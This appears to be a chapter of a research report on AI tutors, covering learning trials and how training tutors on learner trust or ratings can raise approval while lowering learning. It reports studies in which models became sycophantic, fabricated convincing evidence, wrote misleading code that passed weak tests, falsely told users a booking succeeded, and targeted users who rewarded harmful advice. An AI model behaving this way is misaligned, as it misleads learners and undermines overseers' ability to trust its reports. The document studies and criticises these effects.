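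These students also had little opportunity to delegate work to the tutor. They had no homework to hand in, and what they earned depended on a test that the tutor couldn't take for them. The Chinese students' teachers graded assignments that AI could complete. The danger may therefore depend less on how early students can use AI than on whether it can do the work they get credit for.

Students' opinions would not have shown which arrangement worked better. Both AI groups were about 0.2 SD more confident about their test scores than students with only the textbook, but measured gains were 0.34 SD for the group that had to wait before using the tutor and 0.13 SD for the group that didn't. The group that had to wait enjoyed studying at least as much as the other AI group. When asked how long someone should read before turning to the tutor, students answered 15 to 17 minutes on average, far longer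 than the highest-scoring group had waited.

### Encouraging use and explaining how

Gallegos's two trials in Chile come closest to separating how much students use a tutor from how they use it. Before the midterm exam, a random third of students received three emails encouraging them to try the course's tutor. Before the final, a random half received three emails on how to learn from it by asking for step-by-step reasoning, practice questions and feedback, and by checking its answers.

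| | Encouragement | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used the tutor | +11 points | +11 points |
| Perceived usefulness | No clear change | +0.38 SD |
| Exam score | +0.05 SD, not significant | +0.21 SD |

Guidance also raised the share of students who passed the final from 65 percent to about 77 percent. On the business students' two-part exam, the improvement came from questions that required written reasoning, not from multiple-choice questions. This would be expected if the emails led students to practice working through problems.

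Gallegos concludes that learning gains come less from adopting a tutor than from guidance on how to use it. This is plausible, but the encouragement trial is weak evidence that adoption alone does nothing. The emails led only 11 in 100 students to start using the tutor. Even if each of them had gained 0.5 SD, the average across all students would have risen by only 0.055 SD, almost exactly the effect Gallegos found. The difference between the effects of the two sets of emails could also easily be due to chance.

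The evidence that guidance helps is stronger, though the size of the benefit is uncertain (the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 SD). The emails may have improved how students studied in general, since practice questions help with or without AI. Even so, three emails cost almost nothing to send, so a university risks little by trying them.

Students' opinions of a tutor can improve without any gain in learning. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* describes an instructor who taught one section with AI and another without it. The students with AI reported more confidence and were more eager to continue using it, but did no better on supervised exams.

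In Chile, guidance raised both students' exam scores and their ratings of how useful the tutor was. Students rated the tutor just before the final began, so doing well on it can't explain the higher ratings. But the average rating covers all students, and about half of those without guidance had never used the tutor. If Gallegos counted non-users' ratings as zero, more than half of the increase could have come from having more users. The rest might have come from students finding the tutor more useful once they knew what to ask it.

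## Why training a tutor to be trusted can lower learning

In Gallegos's trial in Chile, emails on how to study with a tutor raised both exam scores and students' ratings of the tutor. If most changes that raise ratings also raise scores, developers can safely train a tutor on its ratings. But some things that make learners trust a tutor may be easier to change than how well it teaches, so training on ratings could raise trust while lowering learning.

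### From ratings to training

Developers usually train models on people's opinions with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare replies to the same message. For example, a student who asks why an answer is negative might see two explanations and choose the one they trust more. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had people choose the best of four replies, because people found it hard to give consistent numerical scores.

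Developers then train a reward model, a second model that reads a message and a reply and gives the reply a score, r. They usually fit the scores to people's choices with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

Probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If both replies have the same score, the formula predicts that half of people will choose each. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that 73 percent will choose A, and if A scores 2 points higher, 88 percent will. The reward model can also score replies that nobody has rated, which is necessary because training uses so many replies. Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human choices for a task but used about two million replies to train the language model.

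In the last step, the tutor writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The aim is to maximize

average score − β × drift

Drift (the KL divergence) measures how far the tutor has moved from the starting model. It is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each of the tutor's replies has become, then averaging over the replies. A reply that is now ten times as likely counts as 2.3. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalized. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the tutor may earn high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors.

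In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give a formula for what this training would produce if it worked perfectly. Each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly the training keeps the tutor close to its old behavior. Suppose a tutor responds to requests for help with a hint 80 percent of the time and a full solution 20 percent of the time, and that learners who see both choose the solution 73 percent of the time. The solution's score is then 1 point higher than the hint's.

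| Drift penalty (β) | Share of replies that give the solution |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |

If learners prefer solutions about three times in four, a tutor trained on their preferences with a weak penalty gives solutions more than nine times in ten.

Developers of educational models have begun to use this method. *PERSA* (2026) describes training a model with a reward model and a drift penalty to give feedback in a professor's style, though the preferences reflect that style and not what learners like. *TeachLM* (2025), which describes a model trained on real tutoring conversations, outlines plans to use RLHF next and to collect more student feedback on the model's performance.

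### Other ways that trust becomes a target

Developers can also use the reactions users leave in ordinary chats. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict whether a reply would get a heart emoji, then used it to train a chatbot. Only about 0.1 percent of replies got a heart, but there were enough users to supply 100,000 examples. They name trust as a signal developers could train on in future.

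They also recommend checking a new model's predicted hearts before releasing it. A developer who does this is selecting for approval without training on it directly. The same is true of a developer who runs an A/B test, giving random groups of users different versions and keeping the one with better ratings. Product teams can also select for any other number on their dashboard, such as how many students return the next week.

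Developers can also change a tutor's behavior by editing its written instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a version of ChatGPT that guides students step by step, using instructions written with teachers and other experts. OpenAI chose instructions because it could revise them quickly in response to student feedback, and planned to train the behavior into its main models later. Feedback can include complaints about bad explanations as well as ratings, and OpenAI does not treat approval as the only goal. Its *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) sets out a plan to measure learning over time and use the results to improve its models.

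A single A/B test between two finished tutors is much like a school choosing between products. But a team that tries a small edit every week and keeps the edit if trust rises is in effect training the tutor by hand.

### Choosing a tutor and training one

A simple model shows why choosing and training can have opposite effects. Suppose a tutor has two properties, Q and E. Q is how well it teaches, and E is how easy and agreeable it is, which includes supplying answers and agreeing with the student. Learners' trust (T) and learning (L) are

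T = Q + E

L = Q − 0.5E

So learners like ease as much as good teaching, but each unit of ease cancels the benefit of half a unit of good teaching. Across the tutors on the market, teaching quality (Q) and ease (E) are independent, and each has a variance of 1.

Trust and learning are then positively correlated. Their covariance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the variance of trust is 1 + 1 = 2, and the variance of learning is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The correlation is 0.5 / √(2 × 1.25), or about 0.32.

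Suppose a school picks the most trusted of 10 tutors. If Q and E follow bell curves, the highest of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For trust, that is 1.54 × √2, or 2.18 units, made up on average of 1.09 units of teaching quality (Q) and 1.09 of ease (E). Learning therefore rises by 1.09 − 0.54, or about 0.54. If the school had instead picked the tutor whose students learned most, learning would have risen by 1.54 × √1.25, or 1.72. Choosing by trust gives less than a third of that gain, but it is clearly better than choosing at random.

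A developer starts with one tutor and changes it. Let q be the change in teaching quality, at a cost of kq²/2, and e the change in ease, at a cost of e²/2. The costs are squared because each further improvement is harder than the last, and k is how expensive teaching quality is compared with ease. A developer who trains the tutor to be trusted maximizes

q + e − kq²/2 − e²/2

One more unit of quality adds 1 to trust and costs the developer kq, so the developer raises quality until q = 1/k. One more unit of ease also adds 1 to trust and costs e, so the developer raises ease until e = 1. Learning then changes by q − 0.5e = 1/k − 0.5, which is negative when k is above 2.

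| k | Change in quality | Change in ease | Change in trust | Change in learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2 | +1 | +3 | +1.5 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.25 | +1 | +1.25 | −0.25 |
| 10 | +0.1 | +1 | +1.1 | −0.4 |

Trust rises in every row, so a developer who looked only at trust could not tell which row they were in.

If k is 4 and the developer trains on learning instead, the best plan is to raise quality by 0.25 and reduce ease by 0.5. Learning rises by 0.5 but trust falls by 0.25, so a developer who required every update to pass a trust survey would reject this one, even though it teaches the most.

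These quadratic penalties have a basis in RLHF, where the drift penalty can take exactly the same form. Suppose the quality and ease of the starting tutor's replies are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 1/k for quality and 1 for ease. When β is 1, the penalty for shifting the two averages by q and e is kq²/2 + e²/2. So k is high when the starting tutor's replies vary much more in how easy they make things than in how well they teach.

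When k is 4, the correlation between trust and learning is −0.32 across this one tutor's replies, compared with 0.32 across tutors. Trust is therefore a weak but useful guide for the school, which chooses between tutors. But training chooses between the replies that a single tutor might give, and the replies that learners trust more tend to teach them less. Doubling β would halve the changes in both quality and ease, so learning would still fall, but by half as much.

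### Which assumptions carry the result

The loss depends mainly on three numbers: how much ease harms learning, how much learners reward it, and how cheap it is to change.

If ease had no effect on learning, training on trust would always raise learning by 1/k, and the developer's effort on ease would be wasted but harmless. If instead learners valued ease only half as much as good teaching, the developer would add half as much ease, and learning would fall only when k was above 4.

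The school's 0.54 depends on the bell curves, but the developer's result follows from the costs alone. The developer's result doesn't depend on the correlation of 0.32 across tutors either, so even a correlation of 0.9 would not protect a developer whose k was high.

The model also leaves out the main benefit of trust, which is that more students may use the tutor. Suppose a tutor adds 10 points to the test scores of students who use it, and 40 percent do. The average benefit across all students is 4 points. If training the tutor to be trusted cuts the benefit to 8 points per user but raises the share of users to 60 percent, the average rises to 4.8 points. A school where few students use the tutor might reasonably accept this trade.

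Robotics researchers have found a way to get this benefit without making trust the goal. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot programmed to clear a table with a human partner. People who didn't yet trust the robot stopped it from picking up a wine glass, even though it could do so safely. The robot planned for the team's performance, so it moved plastic bottles first, and people then intervened less often. When it was likely to drop the glass, it sometimes failed with the bottles on purpose so that people would step in. A tutor could similarly begin with problems whose answers students can check, and tell them when it is likely to be wrong.

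### Trust without teaching

Without the algebra, the argument that training on trust lowers learning has four premises:

1. Learners trust a tutor for reasons other than how much it teaches them.
2. Some of those reasons are cheaper to change than teaching quality.
3. Training on trust changes the cheap ones.
4. Learners don't notice that they are learning less.

When training a tutor to be trusted lowers learning, it is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

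*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The four premises establish only the weak form. Learning falls only if at least one of the easy changes also makes the tutor teach worse.

There is good evidence that trust has other causes. In Corbett and Tangen's experiment, chatting with an AI about topics like cats and dogs raised trust in AI about as much as being corrected by one. In an older study, a tutor's voice affected trust but not learning.

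*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulated a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear before entering a building. Adding a reward for gaining the person's trust did not significantly reduce the team's performance. But the robot could gain trust only by giving advice that turned out to be right. If learners could check every reply immediately, training a tutor on trust might make it more accurate, though an accurate tutor can still give away too much.

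A trait that makes learners trust a tutor may not improve its teaching, even if good tutors usually have that trait. This is the "causal" version of Goodhart's law, one of four versions identified by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant and described in *Embedded Agency*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of long answers, which may tend to be better because informative answers take more words. Training a model to write longer answers doesn't make them more informative. Similarly, training a tutor to sound confident doesn't teach it the subject, even though tutors that know the subject may sound confident.

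It is less clear which causes of trust harm learning. Supplying answers probably harms it, judging by the school trial in Turkey and the homework study in China, but nobody has shown how much supplying answers raises trust, as opposed to satisfaction. Warmth may make learners accept more errors, as the emoji-using chatbot did in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, but it could also keep them working. Patience and clear explanations probably increase both trust and learning. So the −0.5 in the model is plausible for a tutor that becomes easier by doing students' work, but probably wrong for one that does so by explaining things better.

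### Which causes are cheap to change

Ziegler and colleagues' experiments suggest that style is easier to train than substance. They used 5,000 human choices to train a model to continue stories in a more positive or descriptive style, and people preferred its text to the original model's at least 86 percent of the time. Training on another 15,000 choices made no clear difference.

For summarizing articles, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 choices from human raters and ended up with what they call "smart copiers", models that mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The raters preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick way to tell whether a summary was accurate.

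This shows that when quality is hard to judge, raters may rely on something they can check quickly, and training then produces more of that. It doesn't measure k, because the tasks differed and the researchers decided how much data to collect for each.

Learners can similarly tell within seconds whether a reply is friendly and gets them past the problem they are stuck on, but it is much harder for them to know whether it will help them next week. A reward model can therefore learn little about that later benefit from their choices. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor even at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

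However, improving a tutor's teaching sometimes takes little work. Bastani and colleagues removed most of the harm from GPT-4 by giving it solutions, common mistakes and instructions to offer hints. The developers of study mode started with instructions alone. For a general chatbot that has never had such instructions, k may well be below 2. It probably rises once developers have made the easy improvements to teaching, because the remaining improvements are harder and the tutor can still become more agreeable. If so, training on trust could help learning at first and harm it later, so a successful first round would be poor evidence that the next is safe.

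How much harm this training can do also depends on how the tutor already behaves. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in how often a model does something is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often it did so before training. For a tutor that already gives the answer 95 percent of the time, p(1 − p) is about 0.05, so training can't make it give answers much more often. For one that usually gives hints but gives the answer one time in five, the figure is 0.16. Training may therefore do the most harm with tutors that developers have designed to hold back answers but that don't do so reliably.

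### What training does with them

Training can make a tutor more agreeable even if the tutor doesn't understand or intend anything. Shapira and colleagues prove that when training is gentle, the change in any behavior is roughly its covariance with the reward model's score across the starting model's replies, divided by β. If replies that agree with a student's mistake tend to score higher than replies that correct it, the trained tutor will agree with mistakes more often.

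They tested this on factual questions where the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40 percent of questions. Keeping the highest-scoring of several replies from a model increased agreement with the user on those questions and reduced it on the others.

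Optimizing for the score had the effect the theory predicts, but on most questions it pushed answers toward the truth, so training on human preferences doesn't make a tutor worse in every respect. The 30 to 40 percent of questions where it didn't are still worrying for a tutor, because the students who most need correcting are those who are wrong.

Training a tutor on learners' own ratings might be worse than training it on other people's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the questions also rate the replies, because a rater who shares the mistake in a question will prefer a reply that agrees with it. Students who rate their own tutor fill both roles. The conjecture is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by having students and teachers rate the same replies, then training a separate tutor on each group's ratings.

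A positive correlation between trust and learning across the tutor's own replies provides some safety, but only if training doesn't go too far. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as a case where a proxy is correlated with the true goal under the starting model's behavior, but optimizing the proxy leaves the true goal lower than it was at the start. In one of its examples, a few simulated self-driving cars try to improve traffic. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short travel times when people drive normally. But cars trained to maximize it blocked the highway ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved fast while everyone on the ramps waited.

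Manheim and Garrabrant call this "extremal" Goodhart, because the correlation no longer holds outside the normal range. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that it is hard to anticipate, since behavior can change sharply as optimization gets stronger. A tutor's reassurance might follow this pattern. A little may help a nervous student keep going, but if the tutor reassures students after every answer, they can't tell which answers were right.

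Laidlaw and colleagues prove that staying close to the starting model can prevent this, and that a weaker correlation requires staying closer. Their five experiments support the idea. In the language model experiment, the model scored 16.4 on the true goal before training, 9.2 after training with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and 16.8 to 16.9 with well-chosen penalties. The "true goal" was itself a larger reward model, so the result shows that the penalty protects against a weak reward model's errors but doesn't show that it protects people.

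The proof also assumes that the correlation is positive to begin with. In the worked model with k at 4, trust and learning are negatively correlated across the tutor's replies from the start, so the drift penalty only limits the damage. Even a positive correlation is not always enough. In Han and colleagues' chatbot, hearts and helpfulness generally went together, yet putting more weight on hearts lowered the helpfulness score by 4 percent and then 16 percent.

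### The reply from reputation

A tutor that has become more trusted and less effective might not stay that way. Students could do badly in exams, blame the tutor and tell their friends, which would force the developer to fix it. Many products are corrected this way, and an experiment on advice gives some support for expecting the same of tutors.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbots trained to advise people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. When the chatbots were trained on satisfaction ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but users' true benefit fell in all three settings. The shopping chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Other chatbots were trained on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the buyer's needs. Language models played the users and raters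 in training, but 200 people then tried two of the shopping chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the user (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People couldn't tell the chatbots apart at first, but they rated the misleading one much lower once they learned how their decisions had turned out, as the reply from reputation predicts. If developers train on ratings collected after people learn the outcomes, reputation could help learners.

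To include this in the worked model, suppose learners eventually find out something about how much they learned, which adds s × L to their trust. A developer who trains on this later trust will put more effort into quality and less into ease. If s is 0.5, learning falls only when k is above 4, and if s is 1, only when k is above 8. Once s reaches 2, training on this later trust never lowers learning. Reputation can help without being perfect, but it has to be fairly strong, and it has no effect if the developer trains on ratings from the end of each session.

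The value of s may be small for tutors. The shoppers could clearly see whether the product had the feature they needed, but a student who gets 60 percent on an exam doesn't find out that a better tutor would have got them to 70. They may blame the exam, the teacher or themselves. The Turkish trial showed that students can do worse without clearly noticing. Students are more likely to catch a tutor in a factual error, so reputation probably protects accuracy better than it protects learning.

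*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, distinguishes goods by when buyers can judge their quality. People can inspect clothes before buying them, and they find out whether they like a wine by drinking it. With credence goods, such as car repairs, they may not know even afterward whether they got what they needed. Tutoring is partly like both wine and car repairs, because students find out whether they enjoy it but may not know whether they learned what they needed.

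In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that letting sellers build a reputation had little effect on how well the market worked, while making them liable for inadequate service had a large effect. A laboratory game differs greatly from a classroom, but the result suggests that tutoring companies would have more reason to care about learning if schools paid them partly according to students' scores on tests taken without help.

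Some students may also mainly want to finish their homework, and they will recommend the tutor that finishes it fastest, even if they learn less from it. In the Chinese county that Strömberg and colleagues studied, AI use kept spreading even though users' exam scores fell. Continued use may therefore be no better than ratings as a measure of learning. Han and colleagues found that new users who gave hearts to more of the chatbot's replies were more likely to still be using it a week or two later. A developer who switched from counting hearts to counting returning users might therefore train much the same behavior.

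The reply applies better to schools than to students. A school can compare classes that use a tutor with similar classes that don't, and switch products if the scores are disappointing. Tutors' reputations would then depend on how much they teach, but only if schools make these comparisons.

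## What happened when models were trained on users' approval

Developers have trained several models on people's approval, and some became more agreeable or more convincing without becoming more accurate. The best-known case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days. None of these models was a tutor, so other experiments have to show whether people trust an agreeable model more and whether students do worse with one.

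Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, but a model can be sycophantic for other reasons, such as when researchers instruct it to take the user's side in an experiment. Such experiments can show how people respond to sycophancy, but not whether training on approval produces it.

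### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter account from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much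 focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop it. The standard evaluations looked good, but none specifically measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the users had responded well.

The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because it measured thumbs ratings, choices between replies and how people used ChatGPT. If training on thumbs ratings makes a model more agreeable because users like agreement, a test that counts thumbs ratings will show an improvement. A tutoring company would make the same mistake if it trained an AI tutor on trust ratings and then checked the result with a trust survey.

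After two days of monitoring, including user feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's written instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to block a release over bad behavior even if the A/B tests looked good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

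OpenAI reversed the update four days after starting to release it, which gives some support to the argument that reputation protects users. But flattery is easy to see. A weekend of monitoring would not reveal an update to a tutor that made students remember a tenth less a month later.

The episode is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account gives figures for how much more sycophantic the model became or how heavily OpenAI weighted the thumbs ratings. Many students use ChatGPT to study, but OpenAI did not report any effect on learning.

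### Wrong answers that convinced more people

A controlled experiment makes the cause clearer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models before and after training them on predicted approval or a close substitute. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. Another wrote Python programs.

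For the passages, the researchers tried two reward models. One predicted whether people would accept an argument as correct, and the other predicted which replies people prefer on a public site for comparing chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. This reward correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, almost as strongly as two people's judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

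Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

| What training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted acceptance of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
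| Predicted chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved of the models' work more often after training, although its correctness barely improved. They misjudged 58.5 percent of the answers from models trained with the first reward. Each question had two options, so they would have misjudged about 50 percent by guessing at random.

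The trained model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, but they often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

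Students would probably be easier to mislead than these evaluators, who had experience, practice with the task and money at stake. However, the models were small, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such tasks. The study is good evidence that training on approval can make people trust a model's answers more without making the answers more trustworthy, but it did not test whether anyone learned from them.

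### Feedback from simulated users

Wen's evaluators were at least trying to identify correct answers, whereas someone who presses a thumbs-up button may be rewarding anything they liked. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small Meta model on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models.

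In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned the error. After training, the model often told users the booking had succeeded. The researchers then used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This stopped the false claims, but the trained model began talking users out of the trip.

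Students who rate a tutor at the end of a session have much the same problem as these travelers, because they don't yet know whether they can do the next exercise alone.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as stealing or taking drugs. Only some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when just 2 percent did, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. It could tell the two groups apart because the conversations included descriptions of the users' personalities.

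A tutor trained on ratings might similarly learn to hand over answers only to students who show signs of wanting them. Average scores could easily hide this. If 2 percent of a school's students each lost 0.5 SD, the school's average would fall by only 0.01 SD. Standard sycophancy tests might not detect it either. Williams and colleagues found that their trained models often did about as well as the original on such tests, and the model that targeted 2 percent of users showed no difference.

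The experiment is limited because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful behavior. It shows what training can do with such feedback, but not how often real people give it. The experiment included no students, but students who reward a tutor for finishing their homework may be much more common than people who reward a therapist for encouraging theft.

### Whether people trust a model that agrees with them

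Training a tutor on learners' trust will make it more sycophantic only if learners trust sycophantic replies more. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people seeking advice trust such replies more, in three experiments with 2,405 participants.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat each person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Afterward, participants completed a questionnaire about their trust in the model's performance, such as whether it was capable and dependable, and its morality, such as whether it was truthful and had integrity. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the questionnaire in an earlier version of the paper.

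| Rating | Difference when the chatbot took the person's side |
|---|---|
| Trust in its performance | +8% |
| Trust in its morality | +9% |
| Quality of its replies | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −10% |

However, the other chatbot in this experiment condemned people's actions whether or not they deserved it, so some people had good reason to trust it less. The researchers left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

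The other two experiments partly answer this objection. Participants imagined themselves in situations where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either agreed with that verdict or took their side. They trusted the reply more when it took their side. A warm, human-like style made little difference to trust, so participants seem to have been responding to agreement and not just to friendliness.

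An AI tutor that praises a wrong algebra answer may not win the same trust as an AI that takes a user's side in a quarrel. Few people ever learn for certain who was right in a quarrel, but a teacher may mark the algebra wrong the next day, and students who remember that the tutor approved it could then trust the tutor less. Cheng and colleagues measured trust right after people read the replies, as a tutor's end-of-session survey would, so their results offer little evidence of how trust changes once people discover a mistake.

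### The cost of a warmer style

It is hard to make a tutor friendlier without also making it agree with students' mistakes, according to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026). The researchers took real conversations with chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on them. They used 1,617 conversations, according to an earlier version of the paper (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025).

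The warmer models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, their error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

A tutor most needs to be accurate when a student expresses an emotion and states a belief in the same message, as in "I'm hopeless at this, but I think it's 12." If 12 is wrong, the kindest response is to help the student find out why.

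Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies in a cold, concise style. Those versions did about as well as the original models or better, so training on the rewritten conversations was not harmful in itself. Instructing models to be warm had similar effects to training them to be warm, but the effects were smaller and less consistent.

The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and math, except that the smallest model's knowledge score fell by 8.6 points. A developer relying on those tests could easily have missed the problem, since the tests don't include users who offer a wrong answer and hope to have it confirmed.

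These models were trained on warm replies that included validating language, not on users' approval, so they may have learned to validate people directly from those examples. Training examples in which the tutor is kind but still corrects the mistake might prevent this. The results give developers who train for warmth a reason to check how the tutor responds to wrong answers, but they don't show that a warm tutor must be inaccurate.

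### Students who debugged with a sycophantic chatbot

*Invisible Saboteurs*, by Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), describes the experiment closest to tutoring. The researchers recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning and gave each two faulty programs to fix. One predicted whether people had high incomes, and the other predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors, such as failing to shuffle the data or remove outliers. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program, with a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

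In both chatbots, a language model that could see the solutions listed any misconceptions in the student's message, and a second model received this list and wrote the reply. In the high-sycophancy chatbot, the second model also had instructions to support the student's beliefs. In the low-sycophancy chatbot, it had no extra instructions and tended to correct the misconceptions simply because they were on the list.

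The researchers tested the chatbots on 80 questions that contained misconceptions. Another language model rated the low-sycophancy reply more accurate 68 percent of the time and the high-sycophancy reply 23 percent of the time. On questions without misconceptions, the two were about equally accurate.

With the low-sycophancy chatbot, students closed 49.3 percent of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one. They closed only 4.8 percent with the high-sycophancy chatbot, a result not clearly better than leaving the program alone. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .003), but its size is uncertain (95 percent interval from about 17 to 72 points).

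Students brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on their advice to a similar degree. But the sycophantic chatbot's advice more often led them in the wrong direction. One student asked it about a mistaken idea, received irrelevant code that supported the idea, and spent several messages trying to get the code to run. The student said afterward, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

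The repaired programs show how well students performed with a chatbot's help, but Bo and colleagues also measured changes in students' beliefs. Before and after using each chatbot, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). After using the low-sycophancy chatbot, they were more confident in correct answers and less confident in wrong ones, but their ratings showed no clear overall change after using the high-sycophancy chatbot.

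This is only weak evidence about learning. The number of statements that students judged correctly did not clearly differ between the chatbots (p = .62), so the less sycophantic one may have made students surer of what they already suspected instead of correcting many of their beliefs. Most of the statements were also about the particular program, and a student who knows that this program is missing a step may not be able to find a different error in another program later.

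Students rated the two chatbots similarly for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment, and for whether they had learned skills for solving such problems in the future. However, they thought the less sycophantic chatbot did more to suggest alternative ideas. They also felt more engaged with that chatbot and believed they had improved the program more when using it.

In interviews afterward, 12 of the 24 students said they noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five mentioned unrelated differences, such as formatting. Only seven described anything like sycophancy. Some students blamed themselves, including one who thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone worse because their own questions were uninformed. If users reasoned like this, a company could offer a bad tutor for a long time without being blamed for it.

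The reliability ratings would have given a developer no reason to choose the better chatbot and no clear reason to choose the sycophantic one. Students' opinions of how much they had improved the program did favor the better chatbot. The problem is therefore less serious than the one Cheng and colleagues found, where people trusted the sycophantic version more.

But the study had only 24 students, so it could easily have missed a small difference in trust in either direction. Such a difference matters more in training than in a single choice between products, because training with a weak drift penalty can turn a modest preference into a large change in behavior.

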